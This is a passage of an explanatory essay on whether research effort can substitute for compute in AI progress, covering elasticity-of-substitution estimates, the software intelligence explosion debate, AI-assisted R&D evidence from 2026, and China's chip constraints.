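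Small errors in the exponents grow large when such a line is extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% wider or narrower while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. This changed the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress, so that conclusion is considerably more reliable than the total.

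A good fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two curves to the same reinforcement-learning runs, one that levels off and one that rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. The curves were often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When the researchers continued training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the rising curve, while one trained on mathematics and programming followed the curve that levels off. Predictions for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

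Tuning can also change which method performs best. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly train a Transformer with plain gradient descent at batch sizes above 128. Smaller batches and settings from a recent paper made plain gradient descent work and reduced its disadvantage against AdamW to a factor of 1.67. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers but have published very little about large LSTMs. With the same effort, the LSTM's exponent might improve, which would shrink the 352-fold advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that a second layer made their LSTM worse, but they couldn't run a full search at every size.

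The choice of test matters just as much. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared ways of training models on a set of mathematics problems. Among models with 1.5 billion weights, imitating correct solutions gave 54% and SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, gave 39%. At 7 billion weights, imitation gave 76% and SimPO 86%. Most of SimPO's apparent advantage at the larger size came from the scoring program, which accepted only answers in a particular format. Under a more flexible rule, the imitation-trained model scored 3.9 points higher and SimPO 4.9 points lower, reducing SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to less than one.

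## Whether research effort can replace more hardware

Some forecasts assume that AI software could soon improve very quickly on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems would take over AI research and find better methods. Those methods would produce more or better AI researchers, who would find still better methods. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. It can happen only if research effort can make up for a shortage of compute. If researchers need more and more compute to find new methods, or if the methods help only in larger training runs, software can't keep improving quickly without more chips.

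### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Let K be the compute available for research and L the amount of research effort, with today's level of each set to 1. Suppose the pace of software progress is

output = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

Today's output is then 1. Ten times the research effort on the same computers raises it only to 2 / (1 + 1/10) = 1.82, and even unlimited effort can't raise it above 2. Ten times as much of both inputs raises it to 10.

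The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. The table compares it with two formulas in which research effort replaces compute more easily.

| σ | Output | 10 times the effort | 100 times the effort | Unlimited effort | 10 times both |
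|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 / (1/K + 1/L) | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | √(K × L) | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling | 10 |
| 2 | ((√K + √L) / 2)² | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling | 10 |

With an elasticity below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace of progress. This matters enormously for forecasts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how software would improve once AI systems did all the research. In their equation, the rate at which software quality, A, improves is proportional to

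A^(−0.01) × E^1.4

where E is research effort. The exponents come from averaging estimates for three subfields of AI by Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Better software means more or better AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A, and the improvement is proportional to A^1.39. Each doubling of A then takes only 76% as long as the last. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

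This calculation gives an explosion, but Chan and colleagues left compute out of it for simplicity. If a shortage of compute held E constant, the same exponents would give a slowdown, because only A^(−0.01) would remain and each doubling would take about twice as long as the last.

### Estimates from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution from the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and they measured how much the laboratories increased their compute per employee in response. They got an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that research effort can easily replace compute.

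They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn little from small experiments and need ones close in size to the largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. With that input, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

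To see why the answer reverses, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages while the largest training runs become 100 times larger. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, even though each operation is cheaper. A laboratory that spends a growing share of its budget on compute could therefore be using more of it because operations are cheaper, or spending more on experiments because it can't do without them.

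The data are too weak to decide between the two assumptions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That ratio of experiments to training is 27 times the one in the press report, though the two sources may define research compute differently. A constant error of that size would not bias the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

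The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, falling to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. A value below 1 implies a limit on how much research effort alone can speed up progress, but if both inputs get equal weight, as in the table, unlimited research effort could still make progress about 300 times as fast.

### The compute behind past discoveries

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used for the papers that introduced 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Nine took hardly any operations, typically because they only made an existing calculation more efficient and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed a lot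 of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many GPUs, took chips with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s.

The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of what Reflection AI used for Beam's main training phase. They also used less compute than the experiments behind RMSNorm, a minor change to how a network rescales its numbers. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the methods that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate, which fits poorly with these figures. The difference may be due to validation, since Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each idea, not the larger runs that later showed how far the Transformer's advantage grew.

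Barnett also had to leave out failed experiments, unpublished work and innovations in post-training, so the real totals were higher. But researchers with fewer chips might have run smaller experiments and stopped the bad ones sooner.

Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold. Good ideas may be taking more compute to find, or researchers may simply have used the chips they had. If the growth continues, a typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, still 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025.

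### The dispute over a compute bottleneck

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He argues that most models of a software intelligence explosion attribute past progress to research effort, when much of it may have come from running a few methods whose gains depend on scale on larger computers. If training compute were fixed, that source of progress would end.

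Ho also thinks small experiments can mislead researchers. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other methods look bad at small scale and work at large scale. For example, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Ho suspects that methods with huge benefits at fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would already have found them. He accepts that far more capable AI researchers might find them.

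Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects to borrowing elasticities of substitution from other industries. An estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing would limit software progress to about six times its current pace, however many AI researchers were added. Forethought finds any limit below tenfold implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the system. It thinks the elasticity most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the limit would be 32 times the current pace, and a thousandfold increase in research effort would make progress about ten times as fast. A bottleneck that weak would hardly matter at first but could stop the explosion later.

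Forethought adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. This doesn't help if the experiments must be near-frontier ones, because the laboratory can use the same algorithms to train a more capable frontier model, and its experiments must then be near that new frontier. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments must have become rarer, yet software progress did not slow down. This is decent evidence that progress doesn't strictly require them, although an individual laboratory could have kept running as many as before by raising its research budget.

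Another reason to doubt a very low elasticity for raw compute is that the production function treats both inputs alike. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited compute would also only double the pace of progress unless research effort grew too. Yet compute has grown far more than the number of researchers since AlexNet, and laboratories still want more of it.

For those who expect an intelligence explosion, fixed training compute is a harder problem than limited data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI researchers could invent methods that learn from far less data, but it concedes that scale-dependent gains could "very plausibly" block the explosion. If doubling the total research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, progress accelerates only when r, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates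 of r are 1.2 to 1.9. If software would have improved half as fast with training compute held constant, r falls to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress slows.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that need scale because their compute was growing so fast. With a fixed compute budget, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. This is plausible, but no leading laboratory has had to work within a fixed compute budget for long.

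The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both estimated the probability of gaining a factor of about 100,000 from software within a year. Forethought put it at 10–40% in 2025, and Ho put it at about 15%.

### AI that improves its own computing

AI can also ease a shortage of compute by getting more out of existing chips. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to discover algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. That saving is significant on a large training run but small compared with the overall trend, since software progress of threefold a year yields another 1% about every three days.

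Rewriting chip code can bring only limited speedups. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a routine runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed, no rewrite can more than double its speed. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71% in the best case, where a rewrite could make it at most 1.4 times as fast. Beam's main training phase reached 21%, so even perfect code would have made it less than five times as fast. The gain also depends on how much of the work AI can improve. If it speeds up routines that take a tenth of the training time, the total can't fall by more than a tenth.

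Tests on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, suggest that AI agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra training speed. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The result for agents comes from a single run, and later models may do much better.

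AI-assisted chip design could achieve more than software research in the long run, because better chips raise the limit on progress. Chan and colleagues mention that AI already helps design chips but do not quantify the saving. They focus on software because a laboratory can use a better model almost immediately, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

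Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers surveyed about using Claude reported a productivity gain of about fourfold, which is about 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, but they expect the benefit per point to keep rising.

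The threshold is as uncertain as the survey. Its calculation is based on software progress reducing the compute needed threefold a year. If the reduction is tenfold, as Ho guesses, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But if the true productivity gain was twofold, the benefit was only about 4% per point.

Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI has helped its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) described a company report that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational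 investment. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both accounts could be true. If new ideas get harder to find, AI may have to contribute more every year just to keep progress steady. The October report is better evidence on acceleration because it rests on a measured trend, while the interview gave one executive's view of what caused the gains.

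The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a bolder conclusion from the year's evidence. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. AI that could replace the best researchers would greatly increase research effort, but it would still be unclear how much that effort could achieve on a fixed supply of chips.

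### China's restricted chip supply

US export restrictions come close to a natural experiment, because they limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy but not how many researchers they can hire. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

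Even so, the best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones. Suppose a laboratory has 7% of the leader's compute and equally good software. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its software improves threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold, so the laboratory should be about a year behind. The actual gap appears to be smaller. Clever engineering probably explains part of the difference, including DeepSeek's efforts to fit its models to its chips.

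This is a badly controlled experiment, though. Two data centres don't represent two countries' total computing power, and Chinese companies have also trained on Nvidia chips. These companies can also copy the leaders' published methods and train on the output of the leaders' models, so their success shows that a laboratory with fewer chips can follow closely, not that it could lead.

Chip scarcity doesn't seem to have made Chinese companies give up experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that experiments take up a similarly large share of research and development compute at these companies as at OpenAI. Barnett argues that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new algorithms in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough chips. The controls could still limit how much those countries gain from the algorithms. For example, Google's researchers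 trained the original Transformers on eight GPUs, but a laboratory with only that many could not have built GPT-3.

### Testing the elasticity directly

Economic estimates can help identify the assumption a forecast depends on. They can't yet show which assumption is right, because the available data come from a handful of companies during years when compute, staff and software all grew together and people did almost all the research. Some models don't address the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves compute bottlenecks to later research.

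Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to apply the two-by-two test to research by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, doubling the research staff may not reveal much about which of the three formulas in the table is right. Under these formulas, twice the research effort on the same computers raises output to 1.33, 1.41 or 1.46 times its original level, and only a very precise experiment could tell those results apart. With 100 times the effort, output would be 1.98, 10 or 30 times its original level. No laboratory can hire 100 times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run that many AI agents if it were willing to take the computers away from other work.
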